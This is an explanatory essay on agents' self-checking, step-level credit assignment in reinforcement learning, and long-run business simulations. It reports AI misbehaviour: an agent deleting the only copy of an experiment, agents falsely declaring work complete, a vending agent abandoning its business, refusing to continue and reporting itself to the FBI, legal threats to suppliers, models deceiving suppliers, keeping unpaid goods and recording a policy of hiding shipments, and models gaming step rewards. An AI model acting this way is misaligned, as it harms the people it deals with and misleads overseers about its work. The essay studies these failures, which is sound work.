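Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. In graph colouring, for example, a solver has to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. A program can check a proposed colouring by looking at each connection once, but finding a valid one may require searching an enormous number of combinations. Even so, a language model that cannot reliably solve such a problem may also be unable to recognise a wrong answer.

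Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati tested this inference with GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024, on graph colouring, Blocksworld and an arithmetic puzzle. GPT-4 performed worse when it criticised and revised its own answers, but solved many more problems when a sound external program checked them. Most of this gain remained when the program had the model try again without giving detailed criticism, so the gain came mainly from having a check that could recognise a right answer.

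This may be because a program checks a colouring with a different, simpler procedure than it would use to find one. A language model uses the same weights for both tasks, so its check lacks the independence a separate evaluator could have.

A small calculation shows how good a self-check has to be. Suppose the first answer is right with probability p. The model accepts right answers with probability a and wrong answers with probability b. If it rejects an answer, it tries once more and is again right with probability p. The check then changes the model's accuracy by

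$$\Delta = p(1-p)(a-b)$$

If half of a model's first answers are right, and it retries each rejected answer once with the same chance of success, a perfect check adds 25 percentage points to its accuracy. A model that accepts 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones gains only five points. One that accepts right and wrong answers equally often gains nothing, however strict it is. Self-criticism lowers accuracy when the model rejects right answers more often than wrong ones, or when its revisions are worse than its first attempts. At least one of these must have happened when GPT-4 criticized its own answers.

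GPT-4 is several generations old. The agents that caught only one in seven first mistakes without help were newer, but nobody had told them to stop and check, so the two results are not directly comparable. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026, it claimed the model was better at catching its own mistakes, but Kaddour's team got mixed results from telling models to search for bugs. Newer models are probably better at checking than GPT-4 was, but this evidence does not show how much better they are on long tasks.

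### Finding the mistake in a finished run

Rahman and colleagues also tested whether models could find mistakes in other agents' work. Six frontier models from 2025 and 2026 received a full trajectory and a definition of a mistake, and had to name the first faulty step or answer that there was none. On software runs, Claude Opus 4.6 found the exact step least often, in 7.2% of cases, and Gemini 3.1 Pro most often, in 26.8%. GPT-5.5 did best on terminal runs, with 32.3%, and reached 63.2% on the science runs, which were much shorter.

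Exact agreement is a demanding standard, because the human annotators did not always choose the same step either. When answers within three steps of the annotated mistake counted as correct, GPT-5.5's score on software rose from 21.9% to 48.7%. The models could often find the right part of the run, but even by this looser standard they missed about half the mistakes.

According to the paper, the models found it far easier to tell whether a run contained any mistake. They were scored by F1, which combines the share of warnings that were right with the share of faulty runs caught. The best models scored 69.9% on software runs and 88.2% on terminal runs, but so many runs were faulty that a judge that flagged every run without reading it would have scored about 68% and 86%. The best score clearly exceeded this baseline only on the short science runs, where it was 80.0% against 54%. The models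 also erred in opposite directions. On software, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the faulty runs but about two in five of its warnings were false, while Claude Opus 4.6 missed roughly two thirds of the faulty runs.

The team then trained its own checker, Scout, from a Qwen3 model with only four billion parameters. It used 1,904 trajectories whose steps carried correct or incorrect labels. Scout first learned to imitate written explanations of these labels, and then practised with rewards for judging the steps correctly. The reward needed some care. Most steps are correct, so a checker that approved everything would be right about all the correct steps and none of the wrong ones, and would earn half marks if the reward averaged the two rates. Rahman and colleagues multiplied them instead. For a run with mistakes, the reward was

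$$r = 0.7\,R_c R_i + 0.3\,v$$

where R_c is the share of correct steps that Scout recognised, R_i is the share of incorrect steps that it caught, and v is 1 if it rightly judged that the run contained a mistake and 0 otherwise. Approving everything now earns nothing.

Rahman and colleagues report that Scout was better at finding the first mistake than the much larger general models, including in science, which it was not trained on. They also used Scout to choose among several finished attempts at the same task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 81.8% of tasks with a single attempt. Choosing with Scout raised this to 90.2%, while choosing with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 84.3%. The benchmark has 89 tasks, so Scout's gain amounts to seven or eight tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, choosing with Scout reached 78.0%, only slightly above the 76.8% that Gemini 3.5 Flash solved alone.

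If these results hold up, they are evidence against the strong claim about architecture. Scout is a small transformer, so the larger models' trouble locating mistakes comes at least partly from their training. Choosing among finished attempts is much easier than rescuing a single attempt in progress. Rahman and colleagues suggest using such a checker during a run but didn't test this.

### Feature lists, notes and tests

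Developers have also tried changing the harness to keep agents from overlooking mistakes or stopping early. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, a post from November 2025, describes how Claude Opus 4.5 failed when engineers asked it to build a copy of the claude.ai website over many sessions. Each session started with no memory of the previous one. Sometimes the agent tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature, so in the next session it had to guess what had happened. Later in the project, the agent would start a new session, see that much of the work was done and declare the job finished.

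In the first session of Anthropic's remedy, an initializer agent expanded the request into a list of over 200 features, each with steps for testing it, and marked them all as failing. It also wrote a script to set up the environment, started a file for progress notes and saved a first version of the code. Each later session ran a coding agent, which was meant to make limited progress, leave the code in working order and record what it had done. The agent in the next session could then quickly learn where the work stood from the notes and the history of saved versions.

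The notes address the loss of memory between sessions, and the list addresses premature stopping, because an agent that sees 150 features still marked as failing has a clear reason to continue. The list also discourages the agent from attempting everything at once. An online summary of *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents* mentions another failure, in which agents marked features as complete without testing whether they worked from start to finish. According to *Seven Mental · 心智七篇*, the coding agent therefore had to try each feature in a browser before recording a pass. It could change only the pass mark on the list, so it couldn't finish sooner by deleting a requirement.

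The evidence comes from experiments Anthropic's engineers ran with their own model. The failures they describe are specific and believable, and they match other findings, such as the false completion reports in τ²-bench. But the post is a developer's account of a design that seemed to work, so we can't tell from it how much each part contributed.

### A separate evaluator

*Harness design for long-running application development*, written by an Anthropic engineer and published in March 2026, describes two problems that remained. Some models lost coherence as the context filled up, or hurried to finish when they seemed to be approaching its limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this so much that summarising the conversation was not enough, and the harness had to start a fresh agent with a written handover. Agents also praised their own work, even when it was obviously mediocre to a person. This was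 worst in visual design, where no test can show whether the work is good.

The engineer's answer to the second problem was to give the judging to another agent. In the version for building applications, the process ran as follows:

1. A planner turned a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. It described what the product should do but left out most technical details, since an early error there would spread through everything built on it.
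2. A generator took one feature at a time. Before it wrote any code, it proposed what it would build and how to test the result, and an evaluator reviewed the proposal until both agreed.
3. The generator built the feature, checked its own work and handed it over.
4. The evaluator used the running application as a person would, clicking through it and inspecting the data. It graded the work on several criteria, and a score below the threshold on any of them sent the feature back with a list of faults.

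The agreed tests could be very detailed. For one part of a program for making video games, there were 27 criteria.

The main comparison used this game maker. A single agent given the same request produced a program that looked reasonable, but its games did not respond to the player's input. The three-agent harness produced a program with a playable game, although the game had rough physics and a wall the player could not get past. The harness run cost more than 20 times as much. A fairer comparison would have spent the same money on the single agent, for instance by running it 20 times and keeping the best program. The harness run also had a much more ambitious specification and extra design guidance, so the evaluator was only one of several differences. The engineer who built the harness also judged the results.

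The evaluator's logs give more direct evidence of its value. In a later test, Opus 4.6 built a music production program in about four hours for $124. The generator handed over a program in which users could not drag clips along the timeline and the record button switched on and off without capturing sound. The evaluator found both faults, but its checking was also limited because it could not hear the music.

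The separate evaluator was still unreliable in early runs. It found real faults, then decided they were unimportant and approved the work. The engineer read its logs for decisions a person would have made differently and rewrote its instructions, repeating this several times before its grades were reasonable. According to the post, making a separate evaluator sceptical was still much easier than making a generator critical of its own work.

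Newer models made parts of the harness unnecessary. Opus 4.5 largely stopped hurrying near the end of its context, so the engineer removed the fresh starts. Opus 4.6 could work coherently for over two hours without dividing the build into separate features, and the engineer moved the evaluator to the end of the run. The evaluator then wasted money on tasks the generator could already do well, but still helped with harder ones. This is informal evidence against the view that the main causes of long-task failure will persist in better models.

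### Who decides what counts as done

Somebody has to supply the standard that an evaluator applies, so adding a separate evaluator arguably only moves the problem. In Anthropic's designs, models wrote much of the standard, including the list of 200 features and the tests that the generator and evaluator agreed on. The engineer supplied the rest. For visual design, the engineer wrote four criteria, gave more weight to originality and overall quality than to technical execution, and showed the evaluator graded examples that reflected personal taste. Even then, the engineer sometimes preferred an earlier version to the final one.

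Somebody still has to exercise judgment, as the objection says, but it can be worth moving that judgment to an earlier stage. If a standard is written before the work starts, an evaluator can apply it without first having to explain away a disappointing result. A person can read a list of features in an hour and notice what is missing, which is far easier than supervising the whole run. A vague question, such as whether the website is finished, becomes many smaller ones, such as whether the new-chat button opens a new chat. Park and Choi's results fit this account, since their stronger model judged changes much better when it had stated requirements to check.

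A list of requirements also leaves things out, since most people would never think to write "do not delete other people's experiments." In one of Rahman and colleagues' examples, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark still scored the run as solved because its test covered only the project. The two judges disagreed about how common such cases were, finding between 3 and 14 solved runs that included an irreversible, destructive action.

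In the hospital project, an evaluator could tick off every item on a list of models, documents and training sessions even if readmissions stayed at 20%. Adding the readmission rate to the list would not help during the run, and the evaluator has no better information than the agent about whether the other items will reduce readmissions.

A rule that the agent may only mark items on its list as passed would stop it from replacing the goal with an easier one. It would also stop the agent from changing the plan for a good reason, such as the nurses refusing the routine. Somebody else would then have to judge the project's progress to decide whether to rewrite the list.

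## Training models to value intermediate steps

An agent would depend less on a fixed list if it had learned from many earlier projects how valuable different intermediate steps are. But most projects provide little information about this. If an agent takes 200 steps and then learns only that it failed, it can't tell whether one bad step ruined an otherwise sensible attempt or the plan was hopeless from the start. Working out how much each step contributed to the result is called credit assignment.

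### One reward for 200 steps

Developers often train agents through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program assigns each attempt a reward, and the training algorithm changes the weights to make the actions in high-reward attempts more likely. An outcome reward depends only on the final result. It might be 1 if repaired code passes its tests and 0 if it doesn't.

A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt with the average. In a group of G attempts with rewards R, attempt i gets the score

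$$\hat{A}_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j$$

If two of eight attempts at a task succeed, GRPO gives each success a score of 0.75 and each failure −0.25, and applies that score to everything the model wrote during the attempt. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, points out that in a failed attempt, a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

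Outcome rewards still work if there are enough attempts, because helpful steps turn up more often in successes than in failures and errors in crediting individual steps average out. But learning becomes slower and noisier as tasks get longer. By Zhang's rough estimate, the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is about 100 times worse in a 100-turn task than in a one-turn task. Some agents trained this way settled into repetitive behaviour, apparently because the signal was too noisy to separate useful actions from redundant ones.

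### Advantage

The value function V gives the expected success from a state. Advantage measures how much better or worse a particular action is than what the agent would usually do there:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here Q(s, a) is the expected success if the agent takes action a in state s and then continues as usual.

In an invented example, an agent succeeds in 30% of its attempts to repair a program. The table shows one failed attempt.

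| Step | Chance of success before | Chance after | Advantage | Credit from the outcome alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the faulty file | 0.30 | 0.60 | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| Writes a correct fix | 0.60 | 0.90 | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| Overwrites a settings file the program needs | 0.90 | 0.00 | −0.90 | −0.30 |

The advantages add up to −0.30, which is the result (0) minus the chance of success at the start (0.30). Outcome training gives that −0.30 to every step, so in this attempt it discourages the correct fix along with the blunder. Crediting each step by its advantage would encourage the fix, but that requires the chances in the second and third columns.

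### Where step scores come from

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues had human raters label each step of written mathematical solutions for correctness and relevance, which is different from judging progress. Setlur and colleagues consider human labeling too expensive to scale.

The alternative is to estimate the chance of success from repeated completions, as Setlur and colleagues did. Math-Shepherd, a 2024 method that Zhang describes, labels a step of a mathematical solution correct if enough of these completions reach the right answer. This takes a lot of computation for long tasks. Ten completions from every point in a 200-step run would be 2,000 completions averaging about 100 steps each, or some 200,000 steps to score one run. Even then, if the true chance of success were 50%, an estimate from ten completions would typically be off by about 16 percentage points.

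In mathematics, a solver can restart from any line of text, but an agent that has sent an email cannot return to the moment before. Zhang shows that a tester can compare two actions fairly if they can restore the exact state and continue from it under the same conditions. A written record alone may not be enough to tell even whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose the hospital agent phones every ward leader who already favours the new routine and emails the others, and all of them agree. If the record doesn't mention who was in favour beforehand, it is equally consistent with phoning working better than emailing and with phoning working worse.

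An approach that needs fewer resources compares actions the agent took from similar points in several attempts. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaStep*, note that these comparisons are unreliable because the result also depends on everything that happened afterwards. Their method gives the step-level comparison more weight when differences in the results come mainly from the chosen action, and relies on the score for the whole attempt when they come mainly from later events. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also combines step-level and whole-attempt credit, but weights them by how improbable the model's response was. Both papers report gains on ALFWorld and WebShop.

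A progress reward model is trained to predict step scores, so it can score new steps without repeated completions. Its training scores can come from people, completions or finished runs. AgentPRM, a version for agents, evaluates actions by their "promise and progress", according to *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026).

### Rewarding a change in the chance of success

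When Setlur and colleagues wrote *Rewarding Progress* in 2024, automatically trained step scores had improved on outcome rewards by only 1 to 2% in reinforcement learning. They thought earlier methods were wrong to reward the chance of success after a step instead of the change the step made to that chance. For example, a search program that keeps the partial solutions most likely to succeed may keep a step that lowered the chance by 5 points from a strong position and discard one that raised it by 20 points from a weaker position.

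Setlur and colleagues also argued that a model other than the learner should supply the estimates of progress. If progress is measured as the change in the learner's own success rate, the training update is in theory the same as with outcome rewards alone, because ordinary training already credits steps, on average, by their advantage. They therefore estimated progress with a second model, which they called the prover. The prover must not be too strong, and one weaker than the learner can still help. In their experiments, a prover with 2 billion parameters worked best for learners with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters.

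Training with the combined reward raised accuracy on mathematics problems by more than 7% over training with outcome rewards, and reached the same accuracy about six times faster. The trained models also solved some problems that the original model had failed in 256 attempts. Setlur and colleagues attribute this to better exploration, since their reward encourages steps that make progress even in solutions that end up wrong. The experiments used small Gemma models and problems whose answers a program could check.

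### Judging a run after it has ended

Judging which steps mattered is easier once the result is known. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses this idea to revise the estimated value of each action after a run. In *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2026) extend the idea by teaching agents to make the same progress estimates during a run that they would make afterwards.

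The researchers first ran a pilot study on WebShop to test whether thinking about progress helps. DeepSeek and GPT-5.1 models had to assess their progress before each action. In one condition they did so directly, and in another the assessment prompt included examples of finished runs with progress estimates that the same model had written knowing how each run ended. As a control, the researchers replaced these estimates with random numbers and invented reasons. The table shows success rates in percent.

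| Condition | DeepSeek | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No progress assessment | 57.4 | 42.8 |
| Direct assessment | 53.5 | 36.3 |
| Examples with random estimates | 57.8 | 45.3 |
| Examples with hindsight estimates | 59.6 | 47.3 |

Asking the models directly for progress estimates made both perform worse. In one case, the model estimated its progress at 80% because it mistook an available colour for one it had already selected. With the hindsight examples, it estimated 45% at the same point and described the colour correctly. But the random examples produced about two fifths of the average gain, so the hindsight estimates themselves added only about two points.

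The training method, RePro, uses the same contrast. The agent estimates its progress at each step, and after the run it reviews the full record and the outcome and estimates again. If p is the later estimate, expressed as a share of the task completed, the step at time t earns

$$r_p(t) = \beta\,(p_{t+1}-p_t)$$

where β sets how much progress counts. The agent also earns a reward for making its running estimates agree with the later ones, in addition to the usual reward for success. Before this training, the models learn the format from successful runs that DeepSeek-V4 has annotated.

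The main comparison tested Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on WebShop. The figures are average percentage success rates near the end of training. GiGPO is an outcome-based algorithm that also compares actions taken after identical observations.

| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.8 | 44.5 | 64.0 |
| GiGPO | 59.8 | 63.6 | 71.8 |
| Outcome training with a prompt to estimate progress | 67.2 | 68.2 | 74.7 |
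| The running estimate used directly as a reward | 70.5 | 70.9 | 70.6 |
| RePro | 76.1 | 79.7 | 80.5 |

When Ma and colleagues kept the annotated examples but dropped the progress rewards, the best success rates fell by 4.7 to 6.6 points, so the rewards helped beyond what the examples provided. Using the running estimate directly was much less reliable. On ALFWorld, it lowered the smallest model's success rate from 78.5% to 65.6%, while RePro raised it to 96.0%. But for the 7-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, merely penalising badly formatted estimates worked as well as RePro.

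These gains show that the agents learned to act better, but it is less clear that they learned to judge progress. Ma and colleagues report that RePro's progress estimates differed by 6 to 32 points between successful and failed runs, while the baseline's differed by less than 2. But this comparison uses RePro estimates made after the run, when the agent knew the outcome, and baseline estimates made during it. A fair test would use estimates made during the run for both.

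Hindsight can also mislead. Asking the nurses for consent may have been the best available step even if they refused, but a reviewer who knows about the refusal may rate it lower. Advantage depends on what could be expected at the time, so an unlucky outcome would not lower the score of a good decision.

### Turning comparisons into a score

It is usually easier to tell which of two attempts at a task is further along than to say whether one is 55% or 63% complete. *World Potential Model* builds a progress score from such comparisons. In ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, seven general models without special training picked the more advanced of two situations 92.5% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers had removed nearly tied pairs in ALFWorld, which made the test easier.

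The method scores progress numerically using milestones based on the task description and one successful expert run. If the task is to put a clean mug in a coffee machine, the milestones might be finding the mug, washing it, carrying it to the machine and placing it inside, with scores of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The judge picks the furthest milestone that the agent's situation matches or exceeds. The models chose correctly 74.7% of the time on average, compared with 15 to 20% for guessing.

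Each step then earns the change in the score Φ, on top of any reward from the environment:

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{env}} + \gamma\,\Phi(x_{t+1}) - \Phi(x_t)$$

Here x is the agent's situation and γ is a discount of at most 1. The agent gains from reaching milestones and loses a little when a step makes no progress. For example, if γ is 0.98 and a step leaves its score at 0.5, it loses 0.01.

The researchers compared this training with GRPO on the same tasks and with the same settings. Success rates are percentages averaged over three training runs.

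| Model trained | ALFWorld, GRPO | ALFWorld, with progress score | ScienceWorld, GRPO | ScienceWorld, with progress score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.9 | 60.5 | 51.6 | 55.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.7 | 72.1 | 66.4 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.4 | 53.6 | 43.0 | 46.1 |

The average gain was 5.1 points. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from good judgment of progress, because the judge was a 32-billion-parameter model, far larger than the models being trained, and its milestones drew on an expert's solution that GRPO did not use.

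The score also differs from V because it measures what the agent has already done, while V measures its prospects of success. If the agent broke the coffee machine after washing the mug, it might keep a score of 0.5 even though V had fallen to zero.

### Scenes that look the same

Robotics tasks show that a judge needs to know what has already happened, in addition to having general knowledge. In one task from *ProgressCompass*, a robot moves each red block to a green mat and back to its original place, one at a time from left to right. A picture of the middle block in the air doesn't show whether the left block has made its trip. In another task, a robot presses the same button eight times, and one model gave nearly the same progress score at every press. GiGPO's comparison of identical observations has a similar weakness, because the same observation can occur at different stages of a task.

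The benchmark has 120 recorded episodes from 24 such tasks. Five progress reward models were off by an average of 15.6 to 31.0 points on a 0-to-100 scale. If progress is spread evenly over that scale, always answering 50 gives an average error of about 25 points. With the right context, the models' errors fell by about four fifths, to between 3.4 and 6.7 points.

That context contained much of the answer. The researchers wrote it by hand, marked where each step began and ended, and started each estimate from the true starting point of its step. The episodes average 4.6 steps, so a judge with this help that always answered "halfway through the current step" would be off by only about five points. When the models instead had to start each step from their own previous estimate, their errors fell by 7 to 70%. The experiment therefore shows that most of the difficulty is in finding one's place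 in the task, but it provides little evidence of how well the models judge progress within a step.

*ProgressCompass* automates this help with general vision-language models, which process images as well as text. One model identifies the current step from the recording and describes what the scene should look like once the step is complete. An unmodified progress reward model scores the step, and another vision-language model checks whether the expected result has appeared. This cut the progress model's error from 25.4 to 9.3 points. When the checker did not receive the expected result in advance, its errors at the ends of steps doubled, and the number of episodes that stalled on an unverified step rose from 7 to 40.

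The system also made smaller errors on unfinished work. In a few recordings that stopped early, every visible action was correct but the task was incomplete. The progress model alone was off by 32.7 points on these recordings, and the full system was off by 7.3.

R²VLM, the estimator in *Recurrent Reasoning with Vision-Language Models for Estimating Long-Horizon Embodied Task Progress*, is a single model that watches a video a few seconds at a time and keeps a written list of which steps are done and which remain. After each snippet, it revises the list and updates its progress estimate. A version that received the whole video at once became less accurate as videos got longer. The table gives average errors on simulated household tasks (ALFRED) and on real videos of people at work (Ego4D).

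| Model | ALFRED | Ego4D |
|---|---|---|
| R²VLM | 2.2 | 19.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.3 | 28.2 |
| GPT-5 | 18.4 | 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from which R²VLM was trained | 27.9 | 28.3 |

The general models were not trained for the test, and newer ones have since replaced them. On the real videos, they did about as well as always answering 50. Even R²VLM identified the current step in only 32% of cases on the real videos, compared with 92% in the simulation. People do the same task in different orders, and their surroundings contain many things unrelated to it.

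Rewards from R²VLM raised a simulated robot's completion rate for whole tasks from 42% to 50%, while rewards from the untrained Qwen model lowered it to 37%. On the longest tasks, which had five steps, the rate stayed at 23% with either set of rewards.

### How step rewards fail

A model in training may find ways to earn step rewards without doing the task. Setlur and colleagues saw this when they set the reward for each step to a strong prover's chance of solving the problem from there. The prover could solve the problem from almost any point, so even a useless step earned a high reward, and the trained models only rephrased the question. Zhang describes a related failure in which a model adds safe steps that increase its total reward but contribute nothing to the answer. One remedy is PURE, a 2025 method that values a state by the lowest-scoring step that follows, so a model cannot make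 up for an error with many high-scoring steps.

Rewarding changes in a score gives some protection against padding. In RePro, the progress rewards for a whole run add up to β times the difference between the last and first estimates, so going back and forth earns nothing overall. *World Potential Model* gives up part of this protection. If future rewards are discounted by γ alone, the scores for intermediate situations cancel. The method discounts future rewards more heavily, so the path to the goal matters as well as the outcome. This speeds up learning about individual steps, but it could in principle favour a route that reaches milestones early over one more likely to succeed.

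The trained model also learns the judge's mistakes. In *World Potential Model*, training helped even though the judge chose the right milestone in only 87% of test cases in ALFWorld and 70% in ScienceWorld. Random errors can average out over many attempts, but systematic errors do not, so a judge that overrates prediction models would teach the hospital agent to build them. Zhang therefore treats such judges' scores only as proxies unless someone has checked them against what happens when a run continues or an action is changed.

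*World Potential Model* needs a successful run for each task, RePro's warmup needs successful examples, and R²VLM learned from thousands of recorded demonstrations. A project that nobody has completed before has no successful runs to learn from, so its milestones are guesses. Progress scores would be most useful for such projects, but that is also where they are hardest to check.

### What training implies about the architecture

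These results suggest that language models' existing architecture is capable of judging progress on tasks like these. R²VLM has the same architecture as the Qwen model it was trained from, yet its error on ALFRED is less than a tenth as large. Its written list helped it track where it was in a task, but it had to learn to maintain that list. On WebShop, training with progress estimates improved agents' results, although merely asking other models for such estimates had made them worse.

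The results don't show that the ability carries over to unfamiliar projects. R²VLM's error on real videos was nearly nine times its error in the simulation. Another architecture might learn more from the same examples, which none of these experiments tests, but finished examples would be scarce for any architecture. R²VLM learned from 11,499 simulated trajectories, and a hospital that got one result every seven months would need about 6,700 years to produce as many. Pooling records from many hospitals would shorten this considerably, but those records would often omit the facts needed to tell which steps had helped.

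## Managing several goals over a long run

A readmissions project takes seven months to produce one result, but a simulated business can run through a year in hours and then start again. Researchers use such simulations to test language models on a manager's work: dividing time and money among competing goals, dealing with other people, and changing the plan when a supplier closes or a customer demands a refund.

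An agent can fail at this for different reasons. In the hospital, it has a memory failure if it learns that the pharmacy cannot check medicines before the afternoon but later schedules a morning discharge. It has a priority failure if it knows that the nurses are waiting for training but spends the week improving its dashboard. It has a failure of progress assessment if it believes that the training has taken place when someone has only put it in the calendar. Each failure would delay the new routine, so an evaluator cannot distinguish them from a final score.

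### One vending machine

In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson, founders of the AI-agent testing company Andon Labs, gave an agent a simulated vending machine and $500. Every part of the job is easy. The agent searches the web for products and wholesalers, orders by email, and checks its money and storage. A second agent handles tasks that would be physical, such as filling the machine, setting prices and collecting cash. A language model writes the wholesalers' replies, and a formula calculates each day's sales from prices, weather, season, day of the week and product variety.

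Each action advances the simulated clock by five minutes to five hours. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the machine's $2 daily fee for ten days in a row. The score is net worth, which is the agent's cash plus the cash still in the machine and the wholesale value of unsold stock. Each model had five runs, and one person played once, for five hours.

| Player | Average net worth | Net worth in worst run | Units sold in worst run |
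|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 0 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 108 |

Newer models have long since replaced all of these, so the scores are out of date, but the variation between runs is still instructive. Sonnet's average was more than twice the human's score, but only three of its five runs increased its net worth, and in at least one it sold nothing. In its best run, it tracked the remaining units and average daily sales of each product, and worked out that sales rose at weekends, which the human player never noticed. Even in that run it managed its stock badly, ordering new products when the machine ran low although it already had some in storage. Of the ten runs by Sonnet and o3-mini, only one ended with more cash than the original $500.

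### What followed a misread delivery

Most of the collapses began when the agent assumed too early that an order had arrived. A supplier had confirmed the order by email and given an expected date. On the morning of that date, the agent told the second agent to fill the machine, although the goods might come later in the day. It received an error because the goods were not in storage. The agent could have solved the problem by waiting a few hours.

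In its shortest run, of about 18 simulated days, Sonnet treated the error as a system failure. It also misread the bankruptcy rule, concluded that ten days without sales meant it had failed, and announced that it had closed the business. When the daily $2 charge continued, it reported a financial crime to the FBI and refused to go on, although it still had $476. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, before the goods came, and then sent the supplier legal threats every day, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its money.

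The agents in these runs first misjudged whether a step had happened, which is a failure to assess progress. They then gave up on a business that still had a good chance of success. One run by Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered after hundreds of useless messages, when the model noticed that a delivery email in its inbox was dated later than its attempt to fill the machine.

Backlund and Petersson checked whether the growing input explained the failures. The agents received only the most recent 30,000 tokens of their history. Sonnet stopped selling on day 102 on average, 51 days after this context window filled, while Haiku stopped on day 8, which was 24 days before its window filled. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the window filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.17, so a full context window doesn't explain the failures.

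That result doesn't rule out another kind of memory failure, because an agent also starts to lose its oldest information once its context window is full. The agents had databases for notes, but Sonnet wrote a long summary every day and never read one back. On the other hand, GPT-4o mini did better with a limit of 10,000 tokens than with 60,000, even though it lost old information sooner. This is only slight evidence against a memory failure, since it comes from five runs per setting of one weak model. GPT-4o mini also sold no more when the researchers removed the daily fee. It often just waited for the next day, which looks more like a failure to prioritize, since nothing had gone wrong.

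### Newer models in a harder simulation

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lasts a simulated year and scores agents only on the money in their account at the end. Some suppliers overcharge or switch the goods, deliveries come late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The agents also have better tools for notes and reminders. Because of these changes, its dollar figures are not closely comparable with those of the first version. The table compares three new models with their predecessors, using averages from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published on 24 September. Every model started with $500.

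| Model family | Predecessor | Its final balance | New model | Its final balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| Grok | Grok 4.6 | $9,047 | Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus | Opus 5 | $11,182 | Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |

The highest average belongs to GPT-6 Astra, at $15,515, while Claude Fable 5.1 reached only $5,422.

The best models now use their tools at a steady rate all year, and Andon Labs sees no sign that their performance declines, so the meltdowns of early 2025 are a poor guide to current frontier models. Apart from this steadiness, the leaders outperform the rest mostly by buying at good prices, either because they negotiate harder or because they find better suppliers. A model could lack this commercial skill and still keep perfect track of its business. Newer models are not always better at it, since Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus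 5.

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, roughly four times what GPT-6 Astra earned. An estimate like this is a weaker comparison than an actual player's score.

A business also has goals that its owner may never write down, such as dealing honestly with suppliers. Under the agents' instructions, only the bank balance counts, and several models acted accordingly. Opus 5.5 cut the prices it had paid its previous distributor by about 21% and presented the lower figures to a new supplier as the real ones. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes, so its memory preserved a dishonest rule. According to Andon Labs, GPT-6 Astra never lied, and it earned the most, so a high score did not require deceit.

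### Twenty machines and one warehouse

An agent running a single vending machine rarely has to choose between goals. In *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), one agent runs 20 machines for 180 simulated days, at workplaces, campuses, apartment buildings, offices and commercial sites. The agent starts with 40,000 yuan. All the machines draw on one warehouse, so a drink sent to the campus is not available for the office. Orders take three days, stock expires, storage costs money, and each visit to a machine costs 35 yuan regardless of how much work is done there. The researchers based customer demand on six months of sales from real machines, but they had to assume how customers respond to prices.

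Five models were compared with a program that follows textbook rules for managing stock. The program sets a target for each product based on the last 30 days of sales, refills every machine weekly and tries small price changes. Final assets are in thousands of yuan, averaged over three runs for each model.

| Manager | Final assets | Stock wasted | Shelf space filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 0.60% | 89% |
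| Textbook program | 211 | 0.17% | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 0.27% | 61% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 1.85% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 0.16% | 32% |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 0.60% | 42% |

All 15 runs made money, but only GPT-6.1 Sol's three runs beat the program. Several of these models are not their makers' strongest, and each had only three runs in one simulated world, but the result shows that a current model can run a business at a profit for six months and still manage it worse than a simple set of rules.

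Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted the least stock, but its machines were completely empty on 25% of site-days, often while the right products sat in the warehouse. It had not forgotten the machines, because a daily report listed what each one contained. It may have prioritized badly, giving too much weight to avoiding waste and visit fees. The scores are equally consistent with it underestimating the cost of empty shelves, because the simulation does not show agents the sales they miss.

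Individual runs give better clues. On day 170 of one run, Kimi K3 planned 49 transfers to its machines after seeing that the warehouse held 4,701 units in total. The simulator rejected all 49 because the warehouse had too little of the requested products. In another run, Kimi K3 ordered the same bundle of 21 products six times, although some of them had stopped selling and 2,158 units of one were already in storage. It could have looked up the exact figures with one query, but it relied on a total and misjudged the state of its business.

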